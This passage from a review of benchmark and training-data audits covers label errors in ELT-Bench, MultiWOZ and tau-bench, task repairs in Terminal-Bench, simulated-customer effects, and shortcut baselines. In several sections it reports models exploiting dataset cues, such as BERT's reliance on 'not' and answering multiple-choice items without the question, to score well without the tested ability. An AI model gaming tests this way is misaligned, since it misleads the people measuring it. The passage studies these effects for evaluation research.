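Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, show that an audit's results can depend heavily on whether it counts whole tasks or individual columns of output. ELT-Bench tests agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent must collect data from several sources, load it into a data warehouse and reshape it into specified tables. Of the 81 failed tasks audited, 82.7% contained at least one benchmark fault. But a task can have dozens of columns, and a fault in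 one was enough to include the task in that figure. Of the 660 columns that didn't match the gold labels, only 33.0% were the benchmark's fault, and the agent had made real mistakes in the rest. The column figure is a better measure of how often the benchmark marked the agent down unfairly.

In one such column, the task was to give each country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba and the gold label was 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Zanoli and colleagues changed the grader to accept equivalent formats like these. They removed 30 columns whose gold labels no reasonable query could reproduce, after three engineers working independently agreed on the right values only 57.8% of the time. They left 32 ambiguous descriptions alone, reasoning that a good agent should be able to handle ambiguity.

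These corrections raised the share of correct tables from 22.7% to 32.5%. A second agent, which used the same model in different software, also rose to 32.5%, from 20.2%, so the small difference between the two agents disappeared. Zanoli and colleagues also checked a sample of 15 passed columns. Engineers agreed with all 15 passes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to 18%.

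Replacing the model made a bigger difference than correcting the benchmark. The first agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, built only 1% of the tables correctly, and switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that to 22.7%. This gain can't be credited to architecture, since the two models may also differ in size and training data.

### Faults that raise scores

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults that raise scores, which an audit of failures would miss, as well as faults that lower them. It sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, whether or not models had answered them correctly. Language models then checked each question for contamination, meaning that the question appears online and so may be in a model's training data. They also checked it against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as having only one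 right answer.

Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models correctly answered 78% of contaminated questions and 76% of the others. They correctly answered 75% of questions that broke two or more writing rules and 84% of the others. Accuracy was lower on these badly written questions in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The effect of contamination varied, with contaminated questions much easier in MMLU (85% against 75%) but slightly harder in eight of the 12 benchmarks.

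These comparisons don't prove that the flaws caused the differences, because badly written questions may also cover harder material. The judges were also unreliable, agreeing with people about contamination only 71% of the time and mostly erring by missing contaminated questions. Still, the results give reason to doubt that correcting a benchmark will always raise scores.

Removing the badly written questions also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the contaminated questions left the order unchanged.

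### Repairing a test without giving away the answer

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, added wrong options written by language models, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But Balepur and colleagues' judges found that the share of questions with more than one right answer had risen from 10% to 22%. In one question, about how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles, the gold label is "zero", but "does not change" is among the new options marked wrong.

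Repairing a task in an agent benchmark can also give away part of the answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and a test program grades each result. In one task about database queries, the instructions specified PostgreSQL but the test required Spark SQL, a different dialect, according to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026). The makers had reviewed the benchmark extensively before release, but users filed more than 50 defect reports within months.

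In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired 28 of the tasks to make Terminal-Bench 2.1. The instructions did not match the test in 16 tasks, 12 tasks depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the release, and 8 had problems such as too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

When a task's instructions and its test disagree, a maintainer can change either. The company Z.ai had earlier repaired 11 tasks by adding whatever the test checked to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues object that this tells the agent part of the solution. They more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, which leaves the task as hard as its author intended. On the task polyglot-c-py, changing only the test raised the average pass rate from 5% to 80%.

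A looser test might also accept wrong solutions, so Buchanan and colleagues had maintainers review each repair. In some cases they changed the instructions. For example, the test for the database task required the agent to leave the database file unchanged, but the instructions had never mentioned this. Adding that requirement to the instructions rules out some solutions without revealing a correct one.

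Some repairs lowered scores. The pass rate on the overfull-hbox task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old test had passed bad work. A broken setup had left it with no correct result to compare against. An audit of failures alone would have missed this. Across 19 agents, scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, but the order stayed similar (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

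The time limit also affected the results. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ended because time ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one set of agent software than with another, but allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap, so the difference was largely in speed rather than ability.

By October 2026, the best score on the repaired benchmark was 87.6%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 more tasks and removed tasks that all the latest models solved every time. Removing tasks that every model passes lowers scores even if the models haven't changed, just as removing failed tasks raises them, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

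### How common weak design is

Auditors tend to choose benchmarks they already suspect, so their results don't show how common such faults are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, in which 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review focused on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

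Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions covered abilities whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". About 39% relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to obtain. Such data can distort a test even if every gold label is right. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

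The review measured what papers reported, and a benchmark may be sound even if its paper offers no evidence for it. The experts didn't re-check individual questions, so their percentages are not error rates. They agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covered too many kinds of task to provide much evidence about any one of them. For dialogue systems, the evidence comes from separate work on benchmarks such as MultiWOZ and tau-bench.

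### The failures that remain

Ansari and colleagues also studied 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still failed on at least three of four attempts after the corrections. One required the model to derive three numbers and add them. On every attempt, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. In ELT-Bench, the agent's most common mistakes were faulty query logic (221 columns) and combining tables incorrectly (157 columns).

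These descriptions identify the mistake but not its cause, which could lie in the model's training data, training objective or architecture. An audit doesn't change the model, so it can't be used to distinguish between these causes. It can show how inaccurate a score is, and therefore how many failures need explaining, but it provides no evidence for or against an architecture.

Measurement faults may also lead to training-data faults. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who train models to score well on flawed benchmarks may reinforce wrong answers and penalize correct reasoning, much as right-or-wrong scoring can encourage guessing. They didn't test this, which would require training the same model twice, once on the faulty gold labels and once on the corrected ones.

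## Dialogue benchmarks re-annotated and re-scored

Researchers have corrected the labels of MultiWOZ, a benchmark for dialogue systems, four times, and have scored the same systems on the old and new versions. The difference in scores directly measures how much bad labels can distort a result. In newer dialogue benchmarks, a language model simulates the customer, so the score also depends on how well that model does this.

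### Tracking a customer's request

Suppose a customer who needs a hotel in Cambridge asks a system to recommend one and book it for six people. The system suggests the Express by Holiday Inn and asks which day the stay should start. The customer replies that they need five nights from Saturday, for six people.

A dialogue state tracker keeps a list of what the customer has asked for and updates it after each message. Each detail, such as the number of people or the length of the stay, goes into a slot. After the first message the tracker should have recorded six people, and after the second it should have added Saturday and five nights.

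Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) give this exchange as an example in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, their revision of the benchmark. In version 2.1, the gold label for the number of people was empty after the first message and became six only after the second. A tracker that recorded six after the first message would therefore have lost the point for that turn.

The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is correct. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the tracker TRADE got 96.6% of individual slots right but only 45.6% of turns. Slot values carry over from turn to turn, so one wrong slot can also make later turns count as wrong, whether the error is in the tracker's output or the gold label.

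### How the labels went wrong

The original *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) collected 10,438 typed conversations from 1,249 crowd workers. One worker played a tourist with a written list of goals. Another played a clerk, who entered the tourist's wishes in a web form to search a database of hotels, restaurants and trains. These entries also served as the gold labels, so no separate round of labelling was needed.

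The clerks in the MultiWOZ conversations were trying to help a customer, and they filled in the form carelessly. Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) found in *MultiWOZ 2.1* that the clerks entered some details a turn late, forgot others, and put some in the wrong slot, such as "Thursday" as a train's departure time. The researchers had other workers re-label the conversations, which changed labels at 40% of turns.

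All five trackers they tested then scored 2 to 4 points lower. The most common correction filled an empty slot with "dontcare" when the customer had said they had no preference. One tracker wrongly left such slots empty 331 times on the old version and 748 times on the new one, so the old labels had apparently hidden a real weakness. But Eric and colleagues corrected both the training and test labels, and they suspect the new labels are harder to learn, so the drop doesn't show how much the old test overstated the trackers' performance.

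Some of the remaining labels were impossible for any tracker to match. In one conversation, a customer asked for moderately priced British food, and the label already included the name of the restaurant that the clerk was about to suggest. Other labels allowed only one form of an answer, so a tracker that answered "6 pm" instead of "18:00" was marked wrong. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) changed the labels for 17.3% of customer messages and accepted several forms of the same answer. The scores of three trackers changed by less than 1.5 points.

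Clerks had also followed different rules in similar situations. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares two conversations in which the clerk suggested a restaurant. Only one of the two labels included the restaurant's name. Han, Liu and colleagues applied a single rule to such cases, and the two trackers that Ye and colleagues followed across all the versions gained about 3 points each.

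### Version 2.4

Ye and colleagues re-labelled the validation and test sets themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. They went through more than 14,000 turns twice, which took a month, and sorted the errors into six types.

| Type of error | What the customer did | Label in 2.1 | Label in 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | Asked for a taxi to the museum of classical archaeology | Museum of archaeology and anthropology | Museum of classical archaeology |
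| Missing annotation | Asked for a place to dine in the centre | Area: empty | Area: centre |
| Not mentioned | Mentioned planning a trip in Cambridge | Hotel internet: no preference | Hotel internet: empty |
| Incomplete value | Accepted a table at Charlie Chan | Name: Charlie | Name: Charlie Chan |
| Implicit time processing | Asked for a train after 10:00 | Leaves at: 10:15 | Leaves at: 10:00 |
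| Unnecessary annotation | Accepted a museum that the system had said was in the centre | Area: centre | Area: empty |

The corrections changed only 2.1% of slot values but affected 41% of turns, because a single wrong slot makes the label for the whole turn wrong. The ELT-Bench audit found a similar difference between the proportions of faulty columns and faulty tasks.

Some of these changes replace one convention with another. Ye and colleagues concede that 10:15 is a reasonable label for a train "after 10:00", but they chose the stated time, 10:00, because nobody could say exactly how many minutes to add. To check their work, they asked five computer science students to compare the old and new labels for 50 test conversations. The students preferred the new labels at about 20% of turns and the old ones at about 1%. Most of the old labels they preferred concerned the word "hotel", which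 customers often use for any place to stay.

Ye and colleagues left the training labels unchanged from version 2.1. Better training labels therefore can't explain any change in scores between the two versions, although the new validation labels may have affected which settings they chose for each tracker.

### Eight trackers on old and new labels

The table shows the joint goal accuracy that Ye and colleagues report for eight trackers on the two test sets, with ranks and means added.

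| Tracker | Version 2.1 (%) | Version 2.4 (%) | Gain (points) | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.36 | 73.62 | 17.26 | 1 to 1 |
| TripPy | 55.18 | 64.75 | 9.57 | 2 to 3 |
| SAVN | 54.86 | 60.55 | 5.69 | 3 to 5 |
| SimpleTOD | 51.75 | 57.18 | 5.43 | 4 to 7 |
| SOM-DST | 51.24 | 66.78 | 15.54 | 5 to 2 |
| SUMBT | 49.01 | 61.86 | 12.85 | 6 to 4 |
| PIN | 48.40 | 58.92 | 10.52 | 7 to 6 |
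| TRADE | 45.60 | 55.05 | 9.45 | 8 to 8 |
| Mean | 51.55 | 62.34 | 10.79 | |

Correcting the test labels raised the trackers' mean score by 10.8 points, the same as the gap between the best and worst trackers on the old test, version 2.1.

The ranking also changed, with SOM-DST rising from fifth place to second and SimpleTOD falling from fourth to seventh. SimpleTOD scored half a point higher than SOM-DST on version 2.1 but almost 10 points lower on the corrected labels. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.67, compared with 0.958 for the repairs to Terminal-Bench.

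The gap between the best and worst models widened from 10.8 to 18.6 points. STAR made 20% fewer errors than TRADE on the old labels and 41% fewer on the new ones, so the wider gap isn't just an effect of higher scores. The bad labels had hidden part of the difference between the two models.

Bad labels lowered some trackers' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. STAR's old score was 77% of its new one, while SAVN's was 91%. Ye and colleagues point out that SAVN already converted variant spellings to a standard form, so it had less to gain from corrected labels. They suggest that SimpleTOD gained little because it writes each value from scratch, while trackers such as TRADE can copy words from the conversation. The designers of TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy had also worked around bad labels in different ways, which made the old comparison unfair.

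The bad labels may have hidden an effect of architecture. STAR and SUMBT choose each value from a fixed list, while the other six trackers generate it or extract it from the conversation. The two list-based trackers averaged 1.5 points higher than the others on version 2.1 and 7.2 points higher on version 2.4. But only two trackers use lists, and Ye and colleagues designed one of them, STAR. The eight also differ in how they prepare the data and in whether they start from a pretrained language model. The 18.6-point difference is between whole systems, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from architecture.

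These results can support either side of the argument about benchmarks and architecture. The gain from correcting the labels was as large as the gap between the best and worst systems on the old labels. On the new labels, that gap is much larger than the gain, so the choice of system matters more than it had seemed to. The corrections raised scores without improving the trackers themselves. STAR still got 26% of turns wrong, and those errors could come from its structure, the noisy training labels or mistakes that Ye and colleagues missed.

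### Agents that serve a simulated customer

Current dialogue agents also act on requests, by changing a booking or refunding an order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained whatever facts the customer needed.

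In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

This kind of grading works only if each task has a single correct outcome, which Yao and colleagues knew was hard to ensure. If the instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. The team ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded.

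In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and found that 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 shop tasks were still invalid in a later version of the original. Four of the six invalid airline tasks didn't specify how to pay or where to send a refund, so an agent could pass only by choosing the same card as the gold label. In one of those four, the customer also wanted a journey of three hours or less, but the gold label included one of seven and a half hours. Yano and colleagues looked mainly at tasks that one model, GLM-5.2, had failed at least twice in three attempts, so they may have missed other invalid tasks.

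A fault in the scoring rule had a much larger effect on one model. The original rule treated an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical failure. It allowed up to three retries and then left the trial out of the average. That makes sense if a server has failed, but some models often produce empty replies themselves, and an empty reply gives a customer no help.

Half of the 150 airline trials of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended in an empty reply. Under the original rule it scored 93.3%, the highest of 11 models and above GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such errors as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. No other model's score changed by more than 7.3 points. Counting only the empty replies as failures would lower Qwen3.5-4B's score to about 47%, because a 93.3% pass rate on the other 75 trials gives 70 passes out of 150. The rest of the drop presumably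 comes from badly formed tool calls and from trials that succeeded only after a retry.

The effect of repairing the invalid tasks is harder to measure, because the repaired versions are also in Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the six repaired airline tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, or from 5 to 14 passes in 18 attempts (three per task). On the 41 airline tasks that Yano and colleagues hadn't modified, its score fell from 95.1% to 85.4%, so the switch to Japanese probably made the tasks harder and hid some of the benefit of the repairs. On the 12 repaired shop tasks, it gained only 2.8 points, about the same as on the unmodified shop tasks.

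GLM-5.2 gained 33.3 points on the repaired shop tasks. But Yano and colleagues chose tasks that this model had failed, and it would probably have passed a few more of them on a fresh attempt even without the repairs. Even a 50-point gain on 6 of the 50 airline tasks adds only 6 points to the airline score, less than a tenth of what the scoring rule added to Qwen3.5-4B's score.

A line in the original prompt that tells the agent to produce JSON, a format for structured data, also affected scores. With that line translated into Japanese, Kimi-K3 often sent the customer JSON instead of ordinary sentences and scored 67.0% on a set of telephone-support tasks. Its score rose to 84.8% after Yano and colleagues deleted the line.

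### How the simulated customer affects the score

A good agent has to cope with real customers' mistakes, but the gold label in these benchmarks is set for a customer who follows the instructions. If the simulated customer departs from them, the agent's score can be wrong.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations about shop tasks, including critical errors in 12%. They reduced these rates to 16% and 6% in a new set of telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer has a simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone instead of making up an answer.

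Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify GLM-5.2's 63 failures on the Japanese shop tasks by cause. It attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the benchmark.

The team then kept the agent and tasks the same but gave the simulator its general instructions in English, while it still spoke Japanese to the agent. Failures blamed on the customer fell from 36 to 12, and GLM-5.2 passed 305 of 342 trials (89%), up from 279 (82%).

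Changing the model that plays the customer has a similar effect. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four customer simulators on the shop tasks. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores varied by about 3 points between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, the full gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 (81.3%) and Claude Fable 5 (90.7%) on the Japanese airline tasks.

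In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original tasks to find out which simulators resemble people. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

Simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and they gave more details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the agent's job too easy, although the study doesn't establish which of these differences raises the score.

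Seshadri and colleagues found that a simulator can both underestimate and overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 shop tasks on which the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulator ranged from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulator runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so some of the rise from 0% to 30.8% would probably have appeared in further runs with the same simulator.

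The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator's results were also further from those of AAVE speakers, so a score based on simulated customers would have hidden much of the problem.

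The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the customer alone for 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations might therefore work on the agent's mistakes and neglect its handling of confused or forgetful customers.

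Even with real customers, the automatic grader's results often differed from the judgments of the people it was supposed to represent. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. They also judged 33% of the conversations that it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may arise because customers can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. But a database check also can't distinguish an agent that explains a refusal well from one that does nothing.

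Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the mismatch for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues tried a longer prompt based on their findings. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

The measures of realism are themselves unreliable. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested them by introducing ten faults into simulated customers, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. The study used software and design projects rather than customer service. Four existing sets of measures detected at most six of the ten faults, and the set adapted from the 451-person study detected none. A new set detected all ten, but the same team had designed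 both the measures and the faults. When the team used the new set to compare six simulators, none came first on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, behaving like real users as a group, and matching the individual user.

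## Audits of training data

Correcting a test doesn't change what a system learned. To find faults in the training data, researchers can read it, or remove an essential part of each item and check whether a model can still find the right answer.

### Unsupported replies in dialogue data

Some dialogue systems are supposed to base each reply on a given text, such as a Wikipedia passage, but they often state things that the text doesn't support. Most researchers tried to fix this by improving the model. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked whether the problem might start in the training conversations. They audited Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, three collections in which people discussed a topic with a relevant text in front of them.

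Dziri and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't fully support it, even if the reply is true. For example, if the text gives only the year a band formed, a speaker who correctly names the drummer is hallucinating, and so is one who says they love the band. Replies that mix supported and unsupported content count as partial hallucinations. A separate category, "uncooperative", covers replies that the text supports but that don't suit the conversation.

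Two linguists classified 200 random training replies from each collection. Their agreement on Wizard of Wikipedia was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Four crowd workers then classified 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia alone, because its texts are the shortest. The linguists found 62.0% of its replies partly or wholly unsupported, and the crowd workers found 74.4%. More than half of the hallucinations in each collection expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences.

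Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each collection, and the same linguists classified 200 of each model's replies to test conversations. GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, reads the text and the conversation as one string. DoHA builds on BART, another pretrained model, and attends to the text and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies.

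| Source of replies | Wizard of Wikipedia: unsupported (%) | Wizard of Wikipedia: uncooperative (%) | CMU-DoG: unsupported (%) | TopicalChat: unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (training data) | 62.0 | 8.5 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 3.6 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 7.1 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The data and the models may both be responsible for unsupported replies. Training rewards a model for imitating the replies in its data, so a model that imitated Wizard of Wikipedia perfectly would produce unsupported replies about 62% of the time. But GPT-2 exceeded that rate by 19 percentage points, which imitation alone doesn't explain. CTRL's rate was less than half of GPT-2's, although CTRL had the same basic architecture and learned from the same conversations.

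The drawback to CTRL's improvement was that many of its replies copied large parts of the text without responding to what the other speaker had said. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 11.7% for GPT-2 and 24.1% for people. On the other two collections, CTRL produced about as many unsupported replies as people did.

The evidence that models amplify the fault is strong for GPT-2 but weaker for DoHA. With 200 replies in each sample, chance could produce a difference of about 9 points, so the evidence that DoHA's rate is higher than people's is convincing only on TopicalChat. The size of GPT-2's increase is also uncertain. If the crowd workers' figure of 74.4% is more accurate, GPT-2's rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was only 7 points higher than people's, and DoHA's was no higher. But the crowd workers may have judged more harshly than the linguists.

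Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the amplification. During training, a model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own, so early errors can lead to more errors. Choosing words partly at random and habits learned from internet text during pretraining may also introduce unsupported claims. The researchers didn't test these explanations, and none of them concerns architecture in the narrow sense. The gap between GPT-2 and DoHA can't be attributed to architecture, because the two models also differ in pretraining.

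The audit doesn't prove that the conversations caused the hallucinations, because internet text is also full of opinions and personal stories. Testing this requires training the same models on corrected replies, such as those in the later FaithDial dataset. Whether all the original replies are faults is also debatable. Saying that you love a band is fine in a casual chat, but it becomes a fault if developers use the chat to train a system that should keep to the text it is given.

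### Guessing the label from part of the item

A shortcut is a pattern across many items, so reading items one at a time won't reveal it, though a careful reader can spot an unsupported reply that way. In 2018, several teams looked for shortcuts with partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested on items with an essential part missing. In natural language inference, the missing part was the premise, the sentence a system should take as true, which left only the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from it.

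In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%.

The shortcuts in SNLI came from how the data was collected. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks", and the neutral hypothesis was that she sells them "to help provide for her family". Workers did this often enough that negation became a sign of contradiction and a stated purpose became a sign of neutrality. The instructions may have encouraged such shortcuts. Their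 example of entailment contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

Removing the items that the classifier got right can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would again predict the label.

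Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a wider survey in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, testing hypothesis-only models on ten inference datasets. On six of them, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. Shortcuts also appeared in a dataset that a program had generated from existing linguistic annotations. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%).

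*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same problem in datasets written by language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data also did better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares some patterns.

A dataset's designers can also build in a shortcut. Fact-checking datasets often include the label "not enough information", and the designers must decide what evidence to show with it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained the model DeBERTa on data in which a fixed placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. The model labelled such items perfectly but recognized none of 54 items whose evidence was related to the claim but inconclusive. The same architecture recognized 69% of those items after training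 on related but insufficient passages, so the failure came from the training data.

### BERT and the word "not"

A striking early result came from a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the system must choose which of two assumptions connects them. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" needs the assumption that getting wet is bad, not that it is good.

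Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. Its best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied.

They then trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Choosing that assumption and guessing on the other items would score about 57% on the whole dataset and 52% on the test section, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

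To remove the advantage, Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each test item, with the claim negated and the other assumption correct. If the negated claim is "you shouldn't take an umbrella", the correct assumption is that it is good to get wet. A system that judges the assumptions by their wording makes the same choice both times and is right once, so it scores 50%. BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored test, and its best run reached 53%.

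The mirrored test gives stronger evidence than the earlier 71% result, because the models it tested had seen complete items in training. On the original test, BERT's median score was 71%, compared with 55% for a recurrent network and 57% for a model that ignores word order, but all three fell to chance on the mirrored test. BERT had led by exploiting the faulty data more effectively, so its apparent advantage as a model was an effect of the dataset. But BERT had only 1,210 training items, so the result doesn't show that its architecture couldn't learn to follow arguments from better data.

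### Multiple-choice questions without the question

These results are dated, because BERT is tiny by current standards and developers no longer train a separate model for each benchmark. But many benchmarks still use multiple-choice items, and researchers can run a similar test on them by hiding the question and showing only the choices.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right choice without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It also scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, that had been revised to remove a shortcut. That version has two choices per question, so guessing gives 50%.

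These scores show how much information the choices contain, but not whether current models use it. Without the extra training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that sees the question needn't rely on cues in the choices.

Leading models can do well on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions, even with no extra training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer choices from three benchmarks, and all 12 beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. To find out how, the researchers read the reasoning that models wrote before answering.

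Some of the reasoning was shallow, as critics had feared. One model favoured 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. On an item about heat-releasing reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine because the other choices all belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the wrong answer.

More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model tried to infer the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Inferring the question takes some of the knowledge that the item is supposed to test, so a correct answer without the question isn't always a sign of bad data. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the model may have seen some of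 the questions during training.

In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues showed three leading models only the answer choices and had them pick an answer and guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guess was wrong. On TruthfulQA, accuracy without the question was 83%, but only 6% of items met this definition. Some of the other correct answers may come from memory, since the audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

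Given the whole question, ten models scored an average of 73% on items with these shortcuts and 77% on the others across 12 benchmarks. Models that relied heavily on the shortcuts should have scored higher on the affected items, though those items may cover harder material, which would hide some of the benefit. Removing the items with shortcuts left the models' ranking unchanged. Shortcuts therefore seem to explain little of the difference between current models on these tests.

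Models can also guess the answers to questions about pictures. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna answered 88.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the image and 54.3% without it. Random guessing accounts for part of the 54.3%, and the 34-point drop shows that the model made extensive use of the image when it had one. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions with and without images. Accuracy fell from 36% to 21% without the images, but the models noted the lack of necessary evidence in only 9.2% of their answers without images.

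Leaving out the choices removes this kind of shortcut. Chandak and colleagues recommend letting the model write its own answer and having a second model compare it with the reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, this method's agreement with a rule-based check was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring of the same problems. In most of the disagreements, the model picked the right choice but couldn't produce the answer itself.

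### Does the model use the shortcut?

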